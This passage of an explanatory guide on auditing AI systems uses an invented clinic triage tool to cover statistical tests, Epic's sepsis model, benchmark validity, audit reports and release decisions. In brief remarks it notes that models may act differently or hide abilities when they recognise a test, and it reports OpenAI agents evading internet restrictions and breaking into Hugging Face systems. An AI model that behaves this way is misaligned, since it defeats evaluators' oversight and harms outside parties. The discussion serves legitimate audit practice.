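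The auditor can also check how often luck alone would produce such a result. If language made no difference, a random 40 of the 300 messages would contain five or more of the 12 misses only about 1.3% of the time. This reasoning works because the clinic was worried about these patients before the test. If the auditor had divided the messages in 50 different ways and reported only the worst group, chance could easily have produced a result like this.

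The auditor could also have found in advance that the test included too few urgent messages from this group. As the table shows, no tool can reach the 95% criterion with fewer than 73 urgent messages. Even if the tool had caught all 40, the lower end of the interval would have been 91.2%. If the clinic wants to hold the tool to the same criterion for this group, it needs to collect extra messages from them, because a random sample of the whole inbox will rarely contain enough.

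### Several messages from one patient

The Wilson formula assumes the messages are independent, meaning the result for one doesn't help predict the result for another. A patient who writes three times about the same infection will probably use similar words each time, so if the tool misses one message, it may miss all three.

Statisticians often correct for this by calculating an effective sample size:

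effective n = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

m is the number of messages per patient, and r measures how similar one patient's results are, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (identical). If the 300 urgent messages came from 100 patients who wrote three each, and r were 0.5, the effective sample size would be 150 and the interval would widen to 91.5%–98.2%.

Anglin found that this correction isn't enough by itself because the interval must also account for the number of people. The hierarchical bootstrap, a computer-intensive alternative, resamples patients and then their messages. It worked well when each person contributed a moderate number of texts but gave needlessly wide intervals when each contributed only a few. The invented clinic has plenty of patients, so its auditor can avoid the problem by choosing one message from each patient.

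### Rare failures and the rule of three

Some failures are so serious that the clinic would want almost none of them. For example, it might want the tool to lose or damage fewer than 1 in 1,000 messages. If the auditor sends 300 messages through the tool and all arrive intact, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

This estimate comes from the rule of three. If a system has no failures in n independent trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The auditor solves (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 to find the failure rate at which a run with no failures would happen only 5% of the time. When f is small, the solution is very close to f = 3/n.

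To support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000, an auditor therefore needs about 3,000 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, the auditor needs about 4,750 in total to support the same claim. The clinic receives 3,000 messages in nine days, so it can easily test whether messages get lost. But to test a claim that the tool misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 urgent messages, the clinic would need 15 months to receive 3,000 urgent messages, and the tool would have to catch every one.

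The trials must be independent and resemble real use. Sending one message 3,000 times would show only that the tool handles that message. A supplier that claims "no failures in testing" should say how many different cases it tried.

### Repeats, new wording and bad days

A language model may give different outputs for the same input, unlike an ordinary program. Many products choose each word partly at random, and even with that randomness turned down, changes in the supplier's computers can alter the result. The invented tool might mark a message on Monday and leave an identical one unmarked on Tuesday.

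The auditor can measure this by running every test message several times. The report should give the average sensitivity and the number of messages whose mark changed between runs. If the tool catches a message three times out of five, the patient's safety depends on luck, which is a different problem from a message it always misses. The company shouldn't report only the best run, since a real patient's message goes through once. Repeats don't enlarge the sample, so seven runs of 300 messages still count as 300 messages, not 2,100. An auditor who put 2,100 into the Wilson formula would wrongly pass the tool at 96%.

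Rewording test messages checks whether the tool responds to their meaning or just their wording. Bean and colleagues point out that small changes in wording can alter a language model's answer, whereas exams for people rarely repeat a question in different words. For the invented tool, someone could replace "chest pain" with "tight across my front" or move the worrying sentence to the end, as long as a nurse checks the new versions. The auditor should reword messages the tool missed as well as those it caught, because rewording only the caught ones could lower the score but never raise it.

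Conditions change too. On a Monday morning, the clinic may receive hundreds of messages at once. A patient may send a photograph with no text, or the model supplier's service may be unavailable for an hour. The auditor can create each of these situations and record what the tool does and how long it takes, since a correct mark that appears at six in the evening doesn't help a patient who needed a reply that day.

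### Proving it for a whole range

Tests of reworded messages cover only the versions that somebody wrote. In *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021), Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues tried to cover a whole range of variation at once with AuditAI, a method for image classifiers. For example, an auditor might require a classifier that looks for eyeglasses to give the same answer for any face turned less than 30 degrees from the camera.

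Checking this pixel by pixel is impractical, since a slight turn of the head changes most of the pixels. AuditAI instead uses a generative model, which can produce realistic images from a compact list of numbers. Ideally, one of those numbers controls the angle of the head. Bharadhwaj and colleagues trained the classifier to work from the same list. The auditor sets a range for the angle, and an algorithm calculates, layer by layer, the highest and lowest values each of the classifier's outputs could take within that range. If the correct answer still scores highest in the worst case, the auditor has proved that the classifier is correct across the whole range.

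The results depended heavily on how much variation the auditor allowed. For a chest X-ray classifier for pneumonia, the method couldn't guarantee a correct answer for 2% of images at a quarter of the reference range, 12% at half the range and 43% at the full range. Up to half the range, people could barely tell the generated X-rays from real ones, so 12% is probably the most relevant figure.

The proof also covers only variations that the generative model can represent. When the researchers tested 1,000 certified images of towers in varying light, small pixel changes could still fool the classifier on 96 of them. They acknowledged that the method depends on the quality of the generative model and doesn't directly involve domain experts.

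AuditAI gives the user a "spec-sheet" with the verified range for each kind of variation, so the user can check whether a new image falls inside it before relying on the classifier. ISO and IEC later published a standard on formal checks of neural networks (Part 2 of the 24029 series, 2023). Such checks are harder to apply to language because nobody has a scale, like degrees for the angle of a head, that covers every way of describing chest pain. An auditor of the invented tool would have to settle for testing a good sample of rewordings, which can reveal a weakness but can't rule one out.

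### Testing the tool where people use it

The tests so far have covered only whether the tool marks messages correctly. A message also has to reach the tool intact, the mark has to appear in the inbox, and the nurse has to notice it. If the tool marks 96% of urgent messages and the nurse opens 98% of the marked ones the same day, only about 94% of urgent messages are opened the same day because of the tool.

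In their August 2026 review, Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents for audits that examined such connections and kept 58. They sorted the connections into three kinds: between the parts of one system, between a system and the place where people use it, and between two or more AI systems. The invented tool has all three, because software passes each message to it, a nurse acts on the mark, and the tool depends on another developer's model.

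Few of the 58 documents offer a ready-made method. Almost two-thirds propose or outline an approach instead of applying an existing one, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard. Only about 10% address whether the connected parts are compatible, and 7% address whether someone has clear authority over decisions. Many measure a model's accuracy and treat it as the performance of the whole system. Davis and colleagues searched for documents in November 2024, so later work may have filled some of these gaps.

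The review also lists four kinds of connection fault known from aerospace, which an auditor can turn into tests:

| Fault | How it could happen in the invented clinic | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Steps happen in the wrong order | The mark appears after the nurse has sorted the inbox | Measure the time from a message's arrival to its mark |
| A change reduces the safety margin | The clinic cuts the time for reading unmarked messages | Ask nurses to work through a full inbox in the time they would really have |
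| Nobody learns of a fault | The tool stops, and every new message looks ordinary | Switch the tool off during a trial and see how long staff take to notice |
| An unfamiliar input gives a strange result | A patient sends only a photograph of a rash | Send photographs, empty messages and very long ones |

Before release, the invented clinic could run the tool silently for a month. It would process live messages, but nobody would see the marks, so errors couldn't affect patients. This would reveal technical faults and show how the tool handles current traffic.

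A silent trial can't show how nurses respond to the marks, so the auditor would also need a practice session. Several nurses could each work through two similar inboxes of old messages, one with marks and one without. Half would start with the marked inbox, so that the order didn't favour either version. The auditor would measure how long each urgent message waited and, above all, whether the marks made nurses slower to find urgent messages that the tool had missed, since that delay would make the patients who sent them less safe.

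### Epic's sepsis model

A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Even a large, secret and well-analysed test can be invalid. Validity can be hard to judge from a developer's figures, as it was for a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018 that scored each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021, an outside team published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

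The researchers summarised the model's performance with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. They measured 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. AUC doesn't measure how often a model is correct, although Tech Brew's *A disease-flagging medical algorithm performs “substantially worse” than reported* (2021) described the model as correct only 63% of the time.

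In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when. Singh thought this definition was of little use to hospitals or patients, who need a warning before anyone suspects sepsis, though he didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong.

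A later Michigan study supported this explanation. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers used its predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 62% of the time when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

Epic told Tech Brew that the 2021 study lacked the validation and tuning that organisations need to do before deployment, and that other research had reached different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* does cite outside tests with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital that relied on the published figures couldn't have known where in that range its own results would fall, so Epic's reply is also a good argument for auditing before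 deployment.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. The new version uses the international consensus definition of sepsis, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reported, and hospitals can now train it on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version.

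The new model is clearly better, but hospitals still can't rely on each other's test results. To catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the study, one health system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those settings, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The researchers also had to leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model can't score them reliably. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so a model that catches 60% of the rest gives useful warning in only about 42% of all cases.

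Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to test the sepsis model locally. They didn't measure whether the model saves lives. It was already in use during their study, so its alerts may have influenced which patients doctors tested and treated for sepsis. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

The invented clinic could easily repeat Epic's original mistake if the auditor took the reference answers from old records, counting a message as urgent whenever it had received a same-day reply. The tool would then score well for matching what staff did, and would be counted wrong for flagging an urgent message they had overlooked. Nurses need to judge the messages themselves, without seeing how quickly anyone replied.

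### What benchmark scores measure

Companies often cite the underlying model's benchmark scores to support claims about a product. Such a score is useful only if the benchmark measures the quality in question, and many benchmark creators offer little evidence that theirs does. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% came with some evidence of validity. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so a reader often can't tell whether one model's lead over another is due to chance.

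About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Two benchmarks for "harmlessness", for example, may define harm differently. The review itself also relied on judgement, and two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately. It covered only papers from leading conferences up to 2024, so it leaves out many of the tests AI companies write for themselves.

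For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. If two benchmarks both measure bias, a model that does well on one should usually do well on the other, and the two rankings should be more similar to each other than to a ranking for reasoning.

Safety benchmarks often ranked models very differently, even when they were meant to measure the same thing. The clearest problem was with BBQ, a popular test of social bias, whose accuracy ranking was closer to those of reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks. A model may therefore score well on BBQ because it is good at reasoning, yet BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model. Two benchmarks might capture different but legitimate kinds of bias, so weak agreement doesn't prove that either is invalid.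 But an auditor shouldn't accept one score as evidence that a system is unbiased.

Similarly, a language model's score on a medical exam might mostly reflect its knowledge of diseases, so the 300 real messages are much better evidence about the invented tool.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. An artificial scenario, a tidy set of questions or a label such as "test case 14" could reveal the test, and a model might then be more careful than it would be in use, or hide an ability. This is a bigger worry when testing how highly capable models behave when they appear to be unobserved than when testing a tool that sorts messages. As a simple precaution, the invented clinic's auditor can still send the test messages through the usual inbox software, in their original form and mixed with ordinary messages.

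## Reporting the findings and deciding on release

The people who decide whether to release a system usually haven't watched the tests, so they depend on the auditor's report. In the running example, the invented clinic's tool stayed within its limit on false alarms but failed its criterion for urgent messages, and it did worst with patients who write in a second language. The auditor has to report these results in a way that the clinic can act on and the company can't easily misquote.

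### What goes into the report

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers scope, assurance level (how much confidence the audit can support), conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Readers could then compare two audits more easily. A report on the invented tool might contain the following:

| Part | What the auditor writes | Entry for the invented tool |
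|---|---|---|
| Scope | The questions the audit covered, and those it left out | Whether the tool marks the right messages and nurses notice the marks, but not whether the company stores messages securely |
| Version | Everything that could change the output | The company's code, its instructions to the language model, the marking setting and the model version |
| Access | What the auditor saw, and what they asked for and didn't get | The tool and the company's development records, but no records of the underlying model's training |
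| Criteria | The pass marks, with the date and the name of whoever approved them | At least 95% of urgent messages, judged by the lower end of the confidence interval, and at most 8% of the others |
| Methods | Where the test data and reference answers came from | 300 urgent messages that nurses identified among the clinic's old ones |
| Results | A result for each criterion and each important group, for every attempt | First attempt. Urgent messages: 96% (interval 93.1% to 97.7%), fail. Second-language patients: 87.5% (73.9% to 94.5%). False alarms: pass |
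| Limits | What the tests can't show | Only 40 urgent messages came from second-language patients |
| Conflicts of interest | Who chose and paid the auditor, and their other ties to the company | The clinic paid a fixed fee, and the auditor has never worked for the company |
| Recommendations | What to repair, who should do it and by when | The company should improve the tool for second-language patients and submit it for a retest on fresh messages |

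Published reports often omit several of these parts. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, reviewed 25 papers on AI evaluation and used them to design an "audit card", a checklist of the context that readers need to interpret a result. It covers six features:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and for what purpose
- how they did it, and how to interpret the scores
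- what access, time, money and computing power they had
- the integrity of the process, which includes how the company chose the auditors, how they were paid and what their contract allowed
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can report errors

For all six, auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. In the invented clinic example, the auditor assumes that next year's messages will resemble the old ones in the test.

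Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier models, published between 2023 and 2025. Each feature got 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. On average, the reports scored fairly well on what the evaluators had tested (1.25) and how (1.15), but badly on access and resources (0.35) and integrity (0.15). Only seven reports specified the evaluators' access or resources. Only three gave any details of selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those details mostly concerned people who had taken the same tests for comparison with the model. Reports from the same company could also differ widely, with four Google DeepMind documents averaging between 0.56 and 1.44 across all the categories.

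These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the evaluation, so a poor evaluation could score well if it was fully described. Many of the 20 reports also came from developers writing about their own models, where the conflict of interest is obvious even if nobody mentions it. The gaps still matter because readers need the missing information to decide how much to trust a good result. For example, finding no serious faults means much less after two days of testing than after two months.

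Official rules do little to close these gaps. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight called for disclosure about the integrity of the process and only two about access and resources, so an auditor has to volunteer the information. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a case where the company volunteered it. Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture to embed evaluators in the company, and said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Disclosure lets readers allow for such a conflict, though it doesn't remove it.

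Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that fuller reporting takes time, which small audit teams may not have. For the hypothetical clinic, the extra work would be modest because the auditor can copy most of the table from the contract and the test plan.

### Wording the overall opinion

Many readers will look only for the overall opinion. The third-party framework of Kim and colleagues offers four, with wording adapted from financial auditing:

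| Grade | Access | What the auditor concludes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inadequate | The auditor could not perform the evaluation |
| 2 | Adequate | The system falls short of baseline expectations in the industry |
| 3 | Adequate | The system meets baseline expectations, but there is no adequate evidence that it meets best practice |
| 4 | Adequate | The system meets best practice and the industry's most advanced standards |

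"Baseline" corresponds to the "basic" column of the framework's maturity matrix, and "best practice" to the "intermediate" and "industry-leading" columns.

The first grade is the most useful idea here because it lets an auditor who has seen too little evidence say so. Without it, the auditor would have to choose between a pass and a fail, or say nothing and let the company announce that an audit had taken place. Financial auditors can similarly issue a "disclaimer of opinion" for accounts they couldn't examine properly. The grade is milder than the adverse inference that Brundage and colleagues recommend, because it doesn't count the missing evidence against the company. A buyer still has to decide whether to trust a system that the auditor couldn't check properly.

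The other three grades compare a system with the rest of its industry, so a high grade means little if the whole industry works badly. Each grade also covers the entire system, so the invented company might earn the third grade for decent records and sensible procedures, and the clinic would learn nothing from it about second-language patients. An auditor who uses such a grade should print the result for each criterion next to it.

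For an audit with fixed pass marks, a short paragraph is better than a grade. The invented clinic's auditor could write:

> The tested version failed the clinic's criterion for urgent messages. It caught 288 of 300 (96%), but in a test of this size, that result is not enough to show that the tool meets the required 95%. It caught only 35 of 40 urgent messages from patients writing in a second language, which is strong evidence that it misses too many of these messages. It stayed within the limit on false alarms. We did not examine how the underlying language model was trained.

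This opinion doesn't call the tool safe or unsafe, because the audit had no criterion for "safe".

### How a narrow finding becomes an endorsement

Suppose the invented company advertises that "an independent audit measured 96% sensitivity against a target of 95%". Both numbers are correct, but most readers would conclude that the tool had passed. A second clinic might then truthfully tell its patients that it uses "independently audited AI", and a patient might take this to mean that someone has checked that the tool won't overlook them.

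Staufer and colleagues warn that readers may assume an evaluation covers more than it does if the report doesn't define its scope. This is especially likely with frontier models because they have so many uses. A finding that a model gives little help with biological weapons doesn't cover cyberattacks, medical advice or the security of the company's computers. But a headline such as "outside experts tested the model before release" suggests that the experts checked all of these areas.

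The auditor can make misquotation harder by putting the verdict in the same sentence as the number, or directly before it, and by listing on the first page what the audit left out. The contract can require the company to quote the opinion in full or not at all, and allow the auditor to publicly correct a misleading advertisement.

### Correcting facts and controlling publication

Auditors can make mistakes, so Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. The auditor could send the company a draft, allow two weeks for written comments, answer each one, and publish a list of the resulting changes. If the invented company showed that the auditor had tested the tool with the wrong setting, the auditor would have to repeat the test. If the company argued that 96% was better than its competitors achieve, the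 auditor could publish that as the company's response without changing the verdict.

A company may want more power than this, such as the right to remove confidential details or to approve the whole report before anyone else sees it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. The article relied on two unnamed people familiar with the discussions. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

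The negotiations concerned embedded assessments, in which evaluators work on a company's premises. According to Reuters, the companies feared that the evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having staff observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

These are reasonable precautions, but confidentiality can conceal evidence of danger. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. For example, GovAI describes the first embedded assessment, in March 2026, in which METR examined the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Details of such weaknesses are important safety evidence, but they could also help an attacker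 or a competitor.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises both companies' replies to the report. Anthropic said the account didn't fit all of its work with evaluators. Evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but it keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. Reuters' sources said both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and one added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

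Anthropic's distinction makes some sense, because a new evaluator is more likely to misunderstand a system or reveal a secret by accident. But a new evaluator also has the most to lose by disagreeing with the company, and a company that chooses its evaluators can keep choosing new ones. An approval right would be easier to defend if it ended on a fixed date and covered only specified kinds of secrets.

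OpenAI has already tried its approach. METR and Redwood Research investigated after OpenAI's models got around restrictions on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) describes the arrangement. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received more than a thousand logs of the agents' activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, which came out in August. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it.

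The investigators said the report left out nothing relevant to their conclusions except where they had marked exclusions, and they praised the access they had received. This suggests that a company can remove secrets without making a report useless. The changes in emphasis and tone are more worrying because readers can't tell that a sentence has been softened, as they can when a paragraph is blacked out. Publishing the company's comments would help, at least where those comments contain no secrets.

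Brundage and colleagues suggest issuing a summarised or redacted report for the public and a full one for the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. People with the power to act on the findings could then see the details withheld from the public. At the invented clinic, the medical director should receive the full report. The company could fairly ask the auditor to omit the company's instructions to the language model from the public version, but not the number of messages the tool missed, since that isn't a trade secret.

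### Four possible decisions

Once the report is final, someone has to choose among four courses:

| Decision | When it makes sense | The invented tool |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The system passed every criterion, and the remaining problems are small | Not an option, because the tool failed a criterion that the clinic had fixed in advance |
| Release with conditions | The system failed, but limits on its use would prevent most of the harm | Possible, if staff can find the missed messages in time |
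| Repeat the test | The test was faulty or too small, and the system may be good enough | Not enough by itself, because a larger test wouldn't repair the fault with second-language messages |
| Stop | No limit on use would contain the harm, or the present way of working is better | Sensible if few urgent messages get a late reply now |

The auditor shouldn't decide whether to release the system, because an auditor who had approved a release would have a reason to defend it at the next audit. For the invented tool, the company decides whether to offer it for sale, and the clinic's medical director decides whether to use it.

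The clinic should also settle in advance who can overrule the director. It would be sensible to let the chief executive cancel a release that the director has approved, for example to save money, but not order one that the director has refused. If the clinic's owners insist on being able to override a refusal, they should have to attach signed reasons to the audit report. Releasing a bad tool usually does more harm than delaying a good one. But patients may be suffering under the present arrangement, so the director should also give written reasons for a refusal.

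The largest AI companies normally decide for themselves whether to release a system. Under the White House accord, a board committee will receive the external auditor's findings, but the auditor cannot veto a release. A government may still intervene, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic withdraw two models.

### A conditional release for the clinic

Suppose the hypothetical clinic's medical director chooses a conditional release. The tool may change only the order in which nurses read messages, and they must still read every message the day it arrives. Messages that arrive after closing count as the next day's.

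These conditions greatly reduce the harm from a missed message. At a sensitivity of 96%, the tool would miss 8 of the 200 urgent messages a month, or about 14 if its true rate were at the lower end of the interval. Each would wait behind the marked messages, which take a little over an hour a day to read at two minutes each. If one nurse reads the marked messages first and then the rest in order of arrival, the tool can delay a missed urgent message by about an hour on an average day. Without the same-day rule, the nurse might not reach it until the next day or later.

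However, the rule requires a lot of staff time. Ten thousand messages a month is about 333 a day, and reading that many takes 11 hours. The clinic would need at least two nurses on the inbox every day, and probably more on Mondays. If it can't provide them, it won't meet the condition in practice.

The medical director should also ask whether the clinic still needs the tool if it can read every message the same day. The tool would move most of the urgent messages to the top, so a patient with chest pain might get a reply in the morning instead of late in the afternoon. That may be worth paying for, but the extra nurse might already have solved most of the problem.

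The release needs a further condition to protect second-language patients. They sent 40 of the 300 urgent messages in the test. If they send the same share of all the clinic's messages, the tool would miss about three of their urgent messages a month, and an unmarked message from one of them would be four to five times as likely to be urgent as one from anyone else. The nurses should read this group's unmarked messages straight after the marked ones. Reading them would take about 80 minutes a day, for about 40 messages, and everyone else's unmarked messages would have to wait during that time. With two nurses, one could read this group's messages while the other started on the rest.

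The permission should also have an end date, since a temporary arrangement that works well enough can easily become permanent. The company has to repair the tool and pass a retest. If the repaired tool caught 98% of urgent messages from second-language patients, the auditor would need about 205 such messages to show that it met the 95% criterion. Collecting them would take almost eight months at about 27 a month, unless the nurses could find enough in older records. The director might therefore set the permission to end after nine months.

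The clinic set its pass mark in advance to resist pressure after the results came in, so releasing a tool that failed arguably defeats the purpose of the mark. The best answer is to decide before testing which failures could lead to a conditional release and under what conditions. If the clinic hadn't done that, the director should record the release as an exception and leave the word "failed" in the report. Lowering the threshold to 93% would be worse, because later readers would think the tool had passed.

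### Whether companies act on the findings

A conditional release depends on the company carrying out the repair. The best available evidence on whether AI companies respond to outside findings is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports on frontier models, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks.

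The researchers judged 179 of these findings to be significant risks and looked for the companies' responses. To count, a response had to be specific and proportionate, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and credit the evaluation. For 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%, the researchers found no such response. They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

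The figure of 14% is closer to a minimum for how often companies act on serious problems. A company might repair a fault without announcing it, or announce the repair without saying who found the fault. Private testing before release, which the British and American government institutes do, could also lead to repairs that this method can't count.

The study shows that outsiders usually can't tell whether a published finding changed anything. The Belfer Center compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concluded that formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently.

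A buyer can create a small version of this by contract. The invented company would have to answer each recommendation in writing within a month, saying whether it accepts the recommendation, what it will do and by when. The auditor would then test the repair instead of relying on the company's statement. If the company hadn't acted, the auditor might have to revise the advice, as Kim and colleagues suggest. For example, the auditor might have recommended collecting more second-language messages, but privacy rules kept the company from storing them.

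### When the conclusion expires

The auditor's conclusion holds only while the conditions that make it valid still apply. Staufer and colleagues list changes that could make an evaluation obsolete, including substantial further training of the model, new system components and use in a new setting. None of the 20 reports they examined said when its results would become obsolete.

Brundage and colleagues want a conclusion to lapse automatically when one of its key assumptions no longer holds. Under their proposal, auditors would carry out periodic in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, with an extra review after a major event such as a new release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor anything that can change quickly, such as a model's behaviour or its settings.

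For the invented tool, the auditor could write these conditions into the report:

| What could change | How the clinic would notice | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The language model or the company's settings | The company must give notice, and the clinic reruns the same batch of old messages every week | The conclusion lapses until the auditor has repeated the tests |
| The share of urgent messages the tool misses | Nurses record every unmarked message that turns out to be urgent | At 15 or more in a month, the auditor investigates |
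| The patients or their messages | The number of marked messages rises or falls sharply | Nurses judge a fresh sample, and the auditor tests the tool on it |
| The same-day rule | Staff count the unread messages at closing time | The medical director reconsiders the release |
| Harm to a patient | A complaint or a report from staff | The clinic suspends the tool while the auditor looks for the cause |

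The weekly batch can reuse messages from the first test. The company may have seen them by then, but the batch only has to show whether the tool has changed, not measure how good it is.

The limit of 15 allows for chance. A tool that really catches 96% of urgent messages would miss about 8 of 200 in an average month, and would miss 15 or more in fewer than one month in 50. The clinic can count misses only because its nurses read every message. If the tool hid the messages it didn't mark, nobody would notice most of its errors. The clinic's count is still probably too low, because a nurse may be slower to recognise an urgent message that the tool hasn't marked.

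A PDF of the audit report on the company's website will look the same after the language model has changed and the conclusion has lapsed, so another clinic might buy the tool based on a conclusion that no longer holds. The auditor could instead keep the report on a web page that shows whether the conclusion is current, suspended or expired, and require the company to link to that page whenever it mentions the audit.

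## Telling non-technical users what was found

The medical director of the invented clinic can spend an afternoon reading the audit report, but the nurses who use the tool can't, and most patients will never see it. Nurses and patients need the human-readable specification, a short account in plain words.

Evaluators rarely write for non-technical users. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a proposal for measuring how AI affects people, points out that test results usually appear as leaderboard rankings, aggregate scores or technical papers. Parents, teachers and clinicians are unlikely to consult these when deciding whether to use a system. Kim and colleagues cite research that found end-users are often an afterthought in the design of responsible AI tools.

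### What a user needs in order to act

The easiest way to choose the contents is to start from the reader's decisions. A nurse at the invented clinic has to decide which messages to read first, how carefully to read the unmarked ones, and what to do if the marks look wrong. To make these decisions well, the nurse needs answers to six questions:

- What is the tool for?
- What must I not use it for?
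- How often is it wrong, and in which direction? A missed message and a false alarm call for different precautions.
- For which patients does it work worse?
- What should I do if I'm in doubt, or if it stops working?
- Who checked it, when, and what did they leave out?

A fact belongs on the page only if knowing it would change what the reader does, which rules out the language model's size and its score on a medical exam. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, cite earlier research which found that documents about AI often fail non-technical readers, such as regulators and campaigners, partly because the technical details don't match the decisions those readers have to make.

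Patients are instead deciding whether to write to the clinic or telephone. They need only a few sentences, separate from the nurses' page.

### Existing documents and their readers

Several kinds of document already describe AI systems to people outside the team that built them, but few suit non-technical users such as nurses or patients.

| Document | Intended reader | Main contents | What is known about its use |
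|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | People choosing or adapting a model | Intended use, performance, biases and limits | Developers often fill in the training details and neglect the evaluations |
| System card | Researchers, regulators and business customers | The developer's safety tests of a model and its safeguards | Little published evidence about lay readers |
| Instructions for use (EU AI Act) | The organisation that uses a high-risk system | Purpose, accuracy, risks, results for particular groups, human oversight | Nothing yet, because the duty starts in December 2027 at the earliest |
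| Graded label | Buyers and managers | A few grades, as on a refrigerator | 16 interviews, mostly with technical staff |
| Source attributes (US) | Clinicians and hospitals | 31 facts about a predictive tool | No public evidence that a clinician opened one |
| Lay summary for a medical device (EU) | Patients | Purpose, risks and clinical results | An outside body must approve it, which doesn't show that patients read it |
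| Impact Assessment Card | Developers, compliance staff and the public | Purpose, benefits, risks, safeguards and contacts | An experiment with 235 people |

Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describe a trained model, so the card for the invented tool's language model would contain nothing about the clinic's inbox. The finding about neglected evaluations comes from a study of cards on Hugging Face, which Bogucka and colleagues cite. System cards are longer documents that companies publish with their most capable models, and they can run to more than a hundred pages.

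The instructions for use required by the AI Act are closer to what the clinic needs. Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must give its customers information that is "concise, complete, correct and clear". Where appropriate, this includes how well the system works for particular groups, so it would cover the invented tool's weakness with second-language patients. But the instructions are meant for the organisation that uses the system, so the clinic would still have to explain them to its nurses and patients.

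EU medical-device law requires the maker of an implant or another device in the highest risk class to publish a summary of the device's safety and clinical performance. If patients are relevant readers, the summary must include a version they can understand. A notified body must validate the summary. The invented tool would need a summary only if regulators put it in the highest class.

### The American rule on source attributes

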